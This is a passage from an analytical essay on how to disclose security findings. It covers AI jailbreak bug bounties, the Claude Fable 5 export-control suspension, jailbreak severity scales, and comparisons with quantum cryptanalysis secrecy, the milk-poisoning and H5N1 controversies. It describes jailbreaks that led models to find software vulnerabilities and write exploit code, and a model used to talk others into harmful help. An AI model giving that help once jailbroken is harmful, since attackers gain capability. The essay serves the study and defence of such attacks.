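Secrecy rules can vary even within one company. Under its general terms on HackerOne, a platform that runs reward programmes for many companies, Anthropic supports a researcher's right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. In summer 2026 it opened a channel on similar terms for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Anyone can report there without a confidentiality agreement and publish after agreeing a date, but reports are unpaid. Researchers may also tell other developers about the same jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference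 between this channel and the one for weapons to outside pressure, because the new channel followed a confrontation with the US government.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a few trusted partners. Three days later, the US government put both models under export controls. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred foreign nationals from using the models, wherever they lived. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

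The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested other models on the same problems, and several less capable ones, including a competitor's, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model from the previous year.

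Anthropic wanted its model back on sale, so an outside opinion is helpful. The company showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty programme. Moussouris, who said Anthropic was not paying her, told The Atlantic that the Amazon researchers had asked Fable to help find and patch bugs, and that the model was working as intended (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests or answers. The classifier stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, but Anthropic did not give a false-positive rate.

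Triage went wrong here. Officials needed to compare the attack's cost with the price of the same help elsewhere. Without that comparison, they couldn't tell what the attacker gained, however alarming a successful jailbreak of a new and powerful model sounded, or how much worse a low attack cost would have made it sound. If Anthropic's tests are right, the alternative was a few queries to Haiku 4.5, so the jailbreak saved an attacker almost nothing.

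### A scale for severity

Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework soon after the model's return, having worked on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It rates jailbreaks from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating adds up scores on four questions:

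- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different targets or kinds of attack does it work on?
- How much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker obtain the technique?

If a jailbreak takes an attacker no further than existing tools, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would probably have received that score. The draft gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell just before then would have been serious because no other tool could find it, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

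The questions about effort and availability cover much of what an attack-cost study measures. An attack scores lower for ease of use if it needs skilled labour or repeated attempts, and lower for availability if the technique takes a long time to find. The scale would be easier to apply consistently if researchers reported these requirements in hours and dollars. But a price alone could not determine the rating, because it leaves out what the attacker gets.

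Researchers can raise the severity rating of their own finding by publishing the method. On the question about availability, a technique scores zero if it took months of specialist work or if a trusted researcher has kept it confidential, while a public technique gets the full score. The increase makes sense because publication does raise the risk, but researchers should state whether a rating applies to the jailbreak before or after publication. Publishing only the attack's cost, without the method, might change the rating much less.

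The total of the four scores sets a minimum level. The assessor can set the final level above this minimum but not below it, which limits how far a developer can play down a bad result, although the developer still assigns the scores. One reason to raise the level is that no fix will be available soon.

A wider industry proposal followed in November 2026, when the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, released a rating system for jailbreaks. It grades them by the capability they add, their scope and how easy they are to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The Forum invited public comments until 21 December and will consider them with its members. A scale shared by several competitors makes reports easier to compare. Barton-Cooper and Gleave had gone further, asking for a standard that no single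 vendor controls and that people outside the companies can also apply.

### Whether developers can fix a jailbreak

An embargo is useful only if someone uses the time to fix the flaw. Google doubts that this approach suits jailbreaks. It says such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it sends users to the feedback buttons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who quote this view, reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

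Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Rapid Response*. They took one example of each jailbreak strategy, had a language model generate many similar ones, and trained a classifier on the results. Their best method cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on jailbreaks similar to the examples, and by more than 15 on less similar variations. This is good evidence that a developer can learn a lot from a single report. But the test jailbreaks were variations on known strategies, and an attacker who studied the new classifier might do better.

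The Fable 5 episode also supports fixing the flaw before publishing. Anthropic had a working fix in under three weeks, well within any of the usual embargoes. In FAR.AI's price comparison, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models withstood the search that broke Google's. FAR.AI announced the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), along with a proposed minimum standard made up entirely of defences that other developers already use. Google's competitors seem to have made the attack more expensive already, though Google may be right that the deeper problem needs years of research. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so its findings are not independent support for his argument.

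Barton-Cooper and Gleave have the better argument on whether to delay publication, because an embargo requires only a fix for the reported flaw. Vendors of ordinary software repair the flaw in the report and wait for the next one, and nobody expects a patch to prevent future flaws. Google's position is stronger if a fix must also make the model resist the next jailbreak. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant, and says that software flaws are more straightforward to find and patch.

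The arguments for fixing the flaw before publishing are less convincing if the repair mainly works by blocking more harmless requests, because the system then becomes less useful to its users. A company that announces a fix should therefore report its false-positive rate and the cost of an adaptive attack on the repaired system.

Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in August 2026, the non-profit AI evaluator Transluce considers whether a fix exists when deciding on disclosure. Transluce wrote the policy to comply with AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations. Transluce says requirement 5.4 of the standard obliges evaluators to publish and follow a disclosure policy for the vulnerabilities they find.

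Under the policy, a flaw counts as a security vulnerability only if malicious people could soon use it to cause concrete harm and a specific technical fix is feasible. Transluce puts universal jailbreaks in this category. It generally tells the developer about such vulnerabilities first and waits no more than 60 days before publishing, unless both sides agree to extend this because the developer is making a real effort. It treats most other problems, such as flattery or bad advice on mental health, as behavioural flaws. For these, it decides case by case whether to give advance notice, based on whether the developer is likely to fix the problem in time and whether customers would benefit from hearing about it sooner. If a chatbot gives harmful advice and no one knows how to stop it, delaying publication mostly keeps its users uninformed.

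The policy has exceptions that matter for attack-cost studies. Transluce may skip the advance notice if a developer offers researchers no legal protection or has a record of retaliating against them. It may also withhold some attack texts to check later whether a fix works on examples the developer has not seen. If a developer gave it privileged access under a confidentiality agreement, that agreement may override the policy.

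### Open-weight models and shared flaws

An embargo is less useful for an open-weight model, because attackers can keep using the old copy after the developer trains a safer version. Companies that host the model can still add filters, so Transluce's policy allows it to inform them as well as the developer. Once those companies have added filters, waiting longer achieves little. The researcher must then choose between publishing an attack that will keep working and withholding it indefinitely. Transluce reserves the right to withhold details that would mainly help malicious people, and mentions open-weight models in particular.

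HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard* reports that the European standard ETSI EN 304 223 expects developers to have contingency plans for models that they can't easily update. Under such a plan, a developer might tell businesses that use the model to add their own checks or switch to another model, but this wouldn't stop someone who is running the old copy in order to misuse it.

An attack that works on one developer's model often works on others, so a private report to one company leaves the rest exposed. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. Each form requires different information, and the rules on what recipients may share also differ.

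Longpre, Zhu and colleagues' (2026) solution is FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool released in July 2026. They based its design on a survey of 12 existing reporting systems and advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations. A researcher answers six required questions, with up to 30 optional fields, and gets a report in a standard machine-readable format. The tool then suggests which developers, coordinators and databases should receive it.

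One of those routes leads to CERT/CC, whose specialists, according to Carnegie Mellon University, will review reports from FLARE-AI and arrange disclosure with the affected companies where they see a need. They can also give a flaw a public identification number, as they do for ordinary software. This is close to the independent clearing house that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want, which would grade jailbreaks, notify every affected developer at once and publish how long each took to respond. When it was released, however, FLARE-AI sent reports only to the few organisations that had agreed to receive them. To reach anyone else, researchers had to download the report and send it themselves.

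How well this works also depends on the quality of the report. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that reports about a model's answers include how often the bad answer appears for relevant prompts. That would help recipients decide how urgent the flaw is and recognise whether it carries over to their own systems. Reports could also include an attack cost for each model, which would show differences that a frequency can't, since a jailbreak might transfer to a second model but take 20 times as many attempts there.

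Telling more companies has its own risks. Project Zero normally shares its reports only with the vendor responsible for the fix, because it has seen wider sharing lead to leaks, slower repairs and arguments about whom to include. A shared embargo also tends to last as long as the slowest member needs. The others can repair their products sooner, but in ordinary software an early patch can reveal the flaw to attackers, who compare the old and new versions to see what changed.

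When a company that runs a model on its own servers blocks a jailbreak, outsiders can see that the model now refuses but can't inspect the fix. One developer can therefore fix the flaw on the first day without exposing the others. The 2024 extraction attack affected only a few services, all running their own models, so the researchers could contact all of them privately. When dozens of developers share a flaw and some of them have released open-weight models, there is no date by which everyone will have fixed it.

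## The case for publishing the cost and withholding the method

Some researchers would publish what an attack costs but withhold the method. A bank deciding when to replace its encryption, or a regulator setting the deadline, needs to know what resources an attacker would require but doesn't have to carry out the attack. Working instructions mostly help attackers and the few specialists who could use them to build a defence or check the result.

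A researcher who takes this position may withhold the method for years, or for good, instead of releasing it on an agreed date. This suits flaws that nobody can fix quickly. The researcher can also publish the cost immediately, so defenders can start planning without waiting for an embargo to end.

The main difficulty is that readers can't check a claim when the researcher withholds the evidence. EFF could answer doubts about its DES machine by publishing the design. A researcher who won't publish the method is asking readers to trust the result, and often has something to gain from a striking number because, for example, a security company sells more when attacks look cheap.

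### Google's estimate

Google's quantum-computing group tried to avoid this difficulty in March 2026. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimated how large a quantum computer would have to be to steal bitcoins and other cryptocurrencies.

The owner of a bitcoin controls it with a private key, a secret number that matches a public key. Elliptic-curve cryptography makes it easy to compute the public key from the private key, but no ordinary computer can do the reverse in a practical amount of time. A large enough quantum computer could, using an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. Whoever has the private key can sign a payment, and most cryptocurrencies offer no way to reverse a fraudulent payment.

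The estimates count logical qubits and Toffoli gates. A logical qubit is a unit of quantum memory protected against errors, and each one needs hundreds of physical qubits, the error-prone devices that engineers build. A Toffoli gate is an elementary operation that is resource-intensive on a quantum computer, so the number of these gates largely determines how long a computation takes. Babbush and colleagues designed two circuits, or sequences of gates. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other needs at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates.

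Earlier designs kept either the number of qubits or the number of gates low, but not both. One needed about 1,100 logical qubits but more than 100 billion gates, while another needed about 200 million gates but more than twice as many qubits. Multiplying qubits by gates gives a rough measure of the total resources needed, and that product was about ten times smaller for Google's circuits than for the best earlier ones.

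Babbush and colleagues then estimated the hardware and time needed to run the circuits. Assuming superconducting hardware with one error per thousand operations, they calculated that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits would be enough, about a twentieth of the previous estimate. At 15 microseconds per gate, 70 million gates take about 18 minutes. Half the work doesn't depend on the victim's key, so an attacker could do it in advance and finish about nine minutes after seeing the key. The Bitcoin network takes ten minutes on average to record a payment, so the attacker might sometimes be able to redirect a payment before it was recorded.

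No such machine exists, so these figures describe what an attacker would have to build. They are still useful to someone planning a migration that will take years.

### Mitigations that don't need the circuit

Papers that withhold code tend to offer less advice on defence, but much of Google's paper is about it. The lasting remedy is post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Babbush and colleagues urge cryptocurrency developers to start switching to it immediately. Some smaller currencies already rely on it entirely.

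Babbush and colleagues also recommend easier measures for the meantime. Owners should stop reusing public keys and expose them as little as possible, because a slow quantum computer could attack only keys that stay visible for days. Against a fast machine, networks could keep pending payments private or have users commit to a payment before revealing its details. These measures don't help owners who have lost their private keys and can't move their coins. About 1.7 million bitcoins sit in an early type of account that leaves the public key exposed, and the total at risk in dormant accounts may be 2.3 million. They suggest that governments could regulate the recovery of such coins as they regulate salvage from shipwrecks.

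A defender can take all of these steps knowing only the size and speed of the machine, which is the best argument for withholding the circuits. That argument doesn't apply directly to jailbreaks, because a developer needs examples of a jailbreak to train a classifier against it. Someone who withholds a jailbreak from the public would still have to give it to the developer.

Google's quantum researchers had published their earlier code-breaking circuits in full, including the most efficient ones for RSA, another widely used cipher. They changed this practice because they thought hostile groups might use the details. They compare their decision to the long embargoes that CERT/CC allows for flaws that are hard to fix. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, add that Google consulted the US government, and they urge other teams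 to do the same.

They also had an unusual reason to support the figure with evidence. A cryptocurrency has value only while people trust it, so an alarming estimate published without evidence could do damage even if it was wrong.

### What the proof proved

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing why. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* gives a toy example in which a program adds two secret numbers and publishes the sum. The person running it can prove that the program ran correctly and produced 5. Anyone can check the proof without learning whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

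In Google's case the secret input was the circuit, and the program was a simulator that tested it. The program did four things:

- It published a fingerprint of the circuit, which commits Google to that exact design.
- It used the circuit's own contents to generate 9,024 test inputs, so that Google couldn't simply pick easy ones.
- It simulated the circuit on every input and checked each answer.
- It counted the qubits and gates and confirmed that they were within the stated limits.

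Google then published a proof that the program had finished without finding a fault. A circuit that was wrong on more than 1% of inputs would have had less than a 1 in 2¹³⁰ chance of passing all 9,024 tests.

The program tested only point addition, the step that makes up nearly all of the attack's cost. The proof covers one circuit for this step with 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, and another with 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million. The full attack repeats the step 28 times, and each repetition also looks up values in a table, which adds 196,608 gates. With the 1,175-qubit circuit, the total is 28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608), or about 81 million gates, which is within the published limit of 90 million. The full attack also needs 16 more qubits than this circuit, for a total of 1,191.

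The proof does not cover that multiplication. *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress*, by the cryptography consultancy Symbolic Software, points out that readers have to rely on earlier literature for the rest of the attack. It also considers how errors build up. If each of the 28 steps were wrong on 1% of inputs and the errors added up, the attack could fail up to 28% of the time. An attacker would then need about 1.4 runs on average, which raises the cost without changing the conclusion.

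The proof also doesn't cover the figure of 500,000 physical qubits. That figure depends on engineers keeping error rates low across a machine far larger than any that exists, and no mathematical proof can establish that they will.

Symbolic Software's broader objection is that a proof lets outsiders verify one claim the researcher has chosen, but doesn't let them study the circuit, improve it or notice a mistake elsewhere in the argument. Symbolic Software accepts that Google's team is credible but worries about who else will say "trust the proof" once publishing a proof instead of the circuit becomes normal.

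Still, Symbolic Software told its clients to start designing every new system with post-quantum cryptography immediately. It reasoned that preparing too early wastes some money, whereas preparing too late exposes secrets permanently. So at least one adviser acted on the cost without seeing the method, as supporters of this position hope. The firm also sells help with such migrations, and it says the argument for preparing was already familiar. Google's figure mainly made it more urgent.

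### A better-looking forgery

The proof also required readers to trust the checking program. About two weeks after Google's announcement, the security company Trail of Bits published its own proof of a circuit that seemed to beat both of Google's circuits on every measure.

| | Google, fewer gates | Google, fewer qubits | Trail of Bits' forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total operations | 17,000,000 | 17,000,000 | 8,300,000 |
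| Qubits | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 |
| Toffoli gates | 2,100,000 | 2,700,000 | 0 |

Trail of Bits had found bugs in Google's simulator, not made an advance in quantum computing. One bug let a circuit use Toffoli gates that the program didn't count, and another let it perform operations that are impossible on a quantum computer. The forged circuit actually used almost six million Toffoli gates, but Google's original verification software accepted the proof as valid.

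Google fixed the program, and Babbush and colleagues released a revised version on 15 April 2026. They say the circuits did not change between versions. Trail of Bits agreed that the bugs did not affect Google's scientific claims.

Any expert would have been suspicious of a claim of zero gates, but the same bugs would have let a dishonest researcher claim two million gates, or any other believable number, and nobody could have told from the proof. For those two weeks, readers who accepted Google's estimate were really relying on its authors' reputation. Trail of Bits concludes that these proofs shift trust from scientific experts to programmers and their tools.

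Trail of Bits found the bugs only because Google had published the simulator with thorough instructions. Anyone who withholds a method should therefore publish the software that checks it. Sceptics can then examine that software, which is of very little use to an attacker.

### Two months of secrecy

Other researchers soon matched Google's circuits. On 1 June 2026, Schrottenloher published a full design with code in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. His circuits need about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. They passed tests on 10,000 random inputs.

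Craig Gidney, who had found Google's improvement, congratulated Schrottenloher the same day. Gidney (2026) explains in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that he had wanted to publish openly, as he had before, and that the proof was a compromise after others questioned whether open publication was wise. The team did not expect the secret to last the year. It had published the key idea four months before the announcement, in a paper on a different quantum algorithm, and Schrottenloher worked out the rest after reading the earlier papers.

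Gidney thinks such secrets would not last even without this kind of leak, and he now says "We should just publish openly." Announcing a hidden solution attracts people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. Criminals and governments can also learn from a proof whom to threaten for the details.

*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that supports his first point. According to Gidney, the contest was a direct consequence of Google's paper, and one of its organisers, Justin Drake, had co-written that paper. More than 100 people, working with AI agents, competed in public to improve a circuit for point addition. By 26 July, the best entry used 1,151 qubits and about 1.3 million Toffoli gates, and the product of these two numbers was half of Google's.

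The contest's task was easier because the circuit received one of the two points as an ordinary number. Long and colleagues adapted the winning design for use in a real attack, which increased its size to 1,162 qubits and 1.68 million gates. Both figures are still below Google's, although Long and colleagues caution that the two teams count resources differently.

The contest also showed a limit of testing on 9,024 inputs. As in Google's proof, the circuit determined the inputs, so contestants could draw a new set by making a trivial change. This was the main change in 19 of the 400 entries that Long and colleagues classified, and about half of the entries they audited combined a redraw with a real improvement. A circuit that is wrong on 1% of inputs would need far too many redraws to pass, but one that is wrong on 0.1% would pass about once in 8,300 draws. Google claims only 99% accuracy,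 which allows for this, but a reader might easily take 9,024 correct answers out of 9,024 as evidence of higher accuracy.

The resources needed for the attack have continued to fall. In *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?*, Guang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) started from a newer estimate of 1,457 logical qubits and 39 million Toffoli gates for the whole attack, which is about 40% below Google's when qubits are multiplied by gates. Using a circuit from the contest, they split the attack into 102 smaller runs of 1,246 qubits and 12 million gates each. Each run is easier to complete without an error, but the total work is almost nine times that of their baseline. Anyone who still quotes Google's March figures in November overstates how much time defenders have.

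### What the secrecy was worth

Nobody could have used the circuits during those two months. In April, in the cryptography mailing list thread *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, the consultant Marin Ivezic estimated that the longest error-corrected computation demonstrated so far ran to about 10,000 operations. Another contributor, Jeffrey Burdges, argued that there was nothing to protect, since a well-funded attacker could hire people to reproduce the result. He also suspected that Google wanted publicity and time to finish its next papers, but he offered no evidence for this. Schrottenloher's paper suggests he was right about how easily others could reproduce the result.

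Ivezic had defended the proof in that thread as arguably stronger than peer review for this kind of claim, but he was more critical after Schrottenloher's paper. In *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, Ivezic (2026) wrote that the open circuits had closed a gap in trust and that security teams could now use the numbers with confidence. This gap was a real drawback of withholding the circuits, since some defenders presumably waited for those two months.

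Two months of secrecy would be much more useful for a jailbreak. An attacker can use a jailbreak the day they learn of it, and Anthropic needed less than three weeks to block the technique that led to Fable 5's suspension, so even a short-lived secret can outlast the repair. But the secret might be harder to keep, because anyone with an account can try to break a chatbot, whereas very few people can design quantum circuits, and attackers can see from a published cost that the attempt is worthwhile.

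The quantum case is therefore weaker evidence against withholding than Gidney's conclusion suggests. It shows that a secret won't last the years a cryptographic migration takes, but that may not matter if the fix takes three weeks.

### Prompts on request

Most AI researchers who withhold a method support their results with something much simpler than a proof. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) had one language model try to talk three leading commercial models into giving harmful help, and it succeeded in four of 15 conversations. He released the scoring code and the judges' explanations. He withheld the prompts because their exact wording could help attackers without adding much for researchers, but he offers them on request to anyone who wants to replicate the study.

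This arrangement depends on one person to keep answering emailed requests and decide which to grant. The paper offers some further details to "verified AI safety researchers" but doesn't explain how he verifies them. It also lists the attacking model among the tools it releases, and withholding a model's prompts achieves little if readers can get the model that generated them.

Even a researcher who obtained the prompts could not check the result well. Owiredu-Ashley held only one conversation for each combination of model and harmful goal, and he warns that the percentages are not stable estimates for any model. A failed second attempt could mean that the first succeeded by luck or that the company has since changed the model. He did not notify the companies, because the general approaches were already widely known.

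In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) gave a GPT-4 agent the public descriptions of 15 known software flaws. The agent exploited 87% of them within five attempts. An average run cost $3.52 and about 40% of runs succeeded, so the cost per success was $8.80. They estimated that a human expert would cost about $25. They withheld the prompts from the public at OpenAI's request, but offered to share them with people who asked.

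The $8.80 includes failed attempts, as an attack cost should, but omits the labour of building the agent. The dispute was about whether the agent had devised the attacks itself. Chris Rohlf, a security researcher, objected in a 2024 blog post that working exploits for many of these flaws were already online and that the agent could search the web. The $8.80 might therefore have been only the cost of finding and running somebody else's code. It would be much more worrying if the agent had worked out the attacks from the descriptions of the flaws. Readers could not tell from the paper which had happened, because they had neither the prompts nor full records of the runs.

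Rohlf needed to see what the agent had done. Proof that it succeeded would not have settled his objection, because he wasn't disputing the success rate. Fang and colleagues could have answered much of his objection without releasing the prompts by reporting how many runs had opened a page containing a working exploit.

### Access for approved readers

Biologists have built a more durable system. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to catch requests for dangerous sequences. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested whether AI could disguise such sequences (*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Science, 2025). Working only on computers, they generated tens of thousands of redesigned versions of 72 proteins of concern and ran them through four screening programs.

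The programs did not reliably detect the redesigned versions, and some did far worse than others. Wittmann and colleagues worked with the programs' makers on a fix before publishing. The upgraded programs flagged, on average, about 97% of the versions judged most likely to keep their harmful function.

The paper describes the problem and the results in general terms. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, holds the sensitive data and methods and releases them in tiers by how dangerous they are. Applicants must say who they are and how they plan to use the material, and experts review each request. The journal Science accepted this arrangement in place of open data.

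An institution can apply the same rules to everyone and will still be there after the authors have moved on. Approved readers can examine everything, so they can catch mistakes that a zero-knowledge proof would miss. Everyone else has to trust the reviewers and the readers they approve. In a field as small as DNA screening, those readers may be a large share of the people able to check the work. Far more people study jailbreaks, many without an employer to vouch for them, so a similar arrangement for AI would have to turn away many qualified critics or approve many strangers.

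### Checking an AI attack cost

A zero-knowledge proof could in principle support a reported AI attack cost if the target were an open-weight model. Such a model is a fixed file, so a researcher could publish its fingerprint and prove that some secret prompt makes that exact file produce a harmful answer. The amount of computation would be a serious obstacle. Google's proof covered billions of processor steps, but even the simple attack that Ehghaghi and colleagues measured on a small model took trillions of operations per request.

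Success is also harder to judge. Google's program could check each answer with exact arithmetic, but whether a chatbot's answer would really help someone build a weapon is a matter of judgement. If another language model grades the answer, the researcher may have found a prompt that fools that model.

A commercial model creates further problems because outsiders see only its answers, and the company can change the model or its filters at any time. A proof would therefore have to show which version produced the answers, when, and with which safeguards switched on. The company whose product failed would have to help by signing each answer with a version number and a date. The researcher could then prove that a set of signed answers met a published standard without revealing the prompts.

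The proof would also have to cover failed attempts. Google only had to show that a good circuit existed, no matter how many bad ones its team had tried. But a researcher who wanted to report a low attack cost could leave out some failed attempts or make them from another account. Long and colleagues had a similar problem with their contest, where they could count the entries people submitted but not the experiments they abandoned at home. To prevent researchers from hiding failures, they would have to commit in advance to the prompts, the test requests and the number of attempts, and the company would have to confirm how many queries it received. Even then, nobody could prove how many hours of labour went into finding the method.

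For now, the most practical way to check a reported attack on a commercial model is to give the prompts to an independent tester, who runs the attack again and publishes the success rate, the bill and the date. This resembles the biologists' system with a single approved reader. Katie Moussouris did part of this job when she read the Amazon report on Fable 5 and gave an opinion on it, but she did not publish a cost. The original researcher can also publish a fingerprint of the prompts, as Google did with its circuits. This costs nothing and lets readers confirm later that the prompts weren't changed.

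The tester has to be quick, because the company will try to block the jailbreak once it learns about it. If a rerun fails the following week, the tester can't tell whether the claim was exaggerated or the repair worked. Companies could solve this by keeping the old version available to the tester for a few weeks.

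## The case for restricting publication

Some findings may be so dangerous that only vetted readers should see them, including what the attack costs. People who take this view usually accept that defenders need to know, but they object to one author deciding alone that everyone else may know too. A researcher can release a restricted paper later but can't take back a published one, just as LAION could not recall the lists that people had already downloaded. If the worst outcome is an epidemic, a mistaken delay is much easier to recover from than a mistaken publication.

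The case for restriction is strongest when defenders can do little with the finding. An embargo is useful only if a fix will arrive, and publishing a cost without a method is useful only if somebody can plan around the number. If neither is true, publication mostly worries the people at risk and gives attackers a lead. The author gets credit for the paper, but the patients, passengers or car owners who bear the risk had no say in its publication.

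### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" in *Information Hazards* (2011) for a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help somebody cause it. The blueprint of a nuclear weapon is an example of what he calls a data hazard. An idea can be hazardous even without data, since a well-prepared team may need only the thought of using fission to make a bomb. An attention hazard arises when somebody points out how useful a piece of already public information is.

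Publishing an attack's cost is mainly an attention hazard, whereas publishing a jailbreak prompt is a data hazard. The cost helps attackers find a promising route sooner, even if the attack has been in the literature for years. Pointing out that a paper contains nothing new therefore answers only part of the objection to publishing it.

Like Gidney, Bostrom warns that trying to hide an idea can attract attention to it. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. He adds that secrecy has often served the people who keep the secrets. He catalogues possible harms but deliberately leaves open how common they are and whether the benefits of publishing usually outweigh them.

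### When the most optimistic researcher decides

Restricting one paper achieves little if another team publishes the same finding. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) showed that this is a problem even when everyone wants what is best for the public. If each member of a group can act alone, and each relies on personal judgement, the group will act more often than it should. One example on the EA Forum is the introduction of rabbits to Australia, which took only one landowner who thought they would do no harm, however many of his neighbours might have disagreed.

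Suppose five laboratories have found the same attack, and publishing it would do slightly more harm than good. Each has a one-in-five chance of misjudging this and publishing. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five hold back is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the attack has about a 67% chance of being published. With 20 laboratories, that chance rises to about 99%. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this with the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth.

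Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle of conformity, under which members of a group give weight to what the others think before acting. If the five laboratories followed a majority vote, they would publish wrongly only about 6% of the time.

The same calculation also counts against giving every laboratory a veto. Suppose publishing would do more good than harm, and each of five laboratories has the same one-in-five chance of misjudging it. If any of them can block publication, they will suppress a useful paper 67% of the time. A veto lets the most pessimistic laboratory decide, so the calculation supports voting rather than a general preference for secrecy. Real laboratories also read the same papers and share many of the same mistakes, so the unilateralist's curse is weaker and voting helps less than in the example.

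The version of *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* published in 2016 concedes that past experience does not clearly support the principle, a passage quoted in the critical essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*. People who acted against the consensus have sometimes been right, and a rule of conformity would have stopped them too.

The model of the unilateralist's curse also assumes that everyone is altruistic. A researcher gains citations or customers from publishing, which makes the curse worse. But the company whose product failed benefits if the study stays unpublished, so it would be unwise to give that company a vote on publication, let alone a veto.

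### Poisoned milk

A paper by Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University modelled a deliberate poisoning of the US milk supply and estimated that such an attack could poison several hundred thousand people. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* accepted it on 20 April 2005. On 27 May Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the US Department of Health and Human Services, asked the National Academy of Sciences not to publish it. He called it a "road map for terrorists", according to Progressive Grocer's *Despite NAS Concerns, Nation's Got Safe Milk, Says Industry*.

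PNAS held the paper while the two sides met on 7 June, then published it at the end of the month without substantive changes. Bruce Alberts, the Academy's president, gave its reasons in an accompanying editorial, *Modeling attacks on the food supply* (Alberts, 2005). He argued that a terrorist could already find all the critical information through a simple web search. He also thought publication could make the country safer, because states and the public would press the dairy industry to finish improving its pasteurisation. In *Bioterror paper gets online* (Check, 2005), Simonson's spokesman said that he respected the decision but disagreed with it.

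The request came too late to keep much secret. Wein had briefed health and homeland security officials the previous September and described the scenario that May in the *New York Times*, where millions of people could read the conclusion. The delay kept the full model from specialists for about a month.

In the paper, Wein and Liu also calculated that testing milk before it was processed could eliminate the threat for less than one cent per gallon. Rigoglioso (2005), writing for Stanford's business school, reported about one cent per half-gallon, which is more than twice as much. Drivers already waited for an antibiotic residue test, and the 15-minute toxin test would run during that wait. Wein also wanted regulators to make some voluntary precautions compulsory, such as locking tanks. If HHS had succeeded, outsiders would not have seen these proposals or the description of the threat.

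Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association made the industry's case at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply*. He argued that terrorists may already know where to look, but that publicity can prompt copycats, including disturbed people who would never have searched for the information. This is Bostrom's attention hazard, and Alberts's point about web searches doesn't address it. Detlefsen also wanted to avoid frightening consumers away from milk, a concern harder to separate from the industry's sales.

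Detlefsen also thought the paper was wrong. Government scientists had studied the scenario in the 1950s and concluded that pasteurisation would make the threat negligible. Wein, who had relied on research into other foods, reached a more alarming conclusion. Detlefsen conceded that neither the old study nor a more recent one on milk was public. If those studies were right, secrecy had made the published estimate less accurate, because the people who could have corrected it had withheld the evidence. Detlefsen also described new seals on milk tankers and other improvements that the industry had made without publicity, while Wein was complaining that he could see no change.

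### Bird flu in ferrets

The argument for restriction was initially stronger in the H5N1 case, because the work involved experiments with a dangerous virus and not just a model. H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people and does not spread easily between them. In 2011, two teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States submitted papers on altered viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in influenza research.

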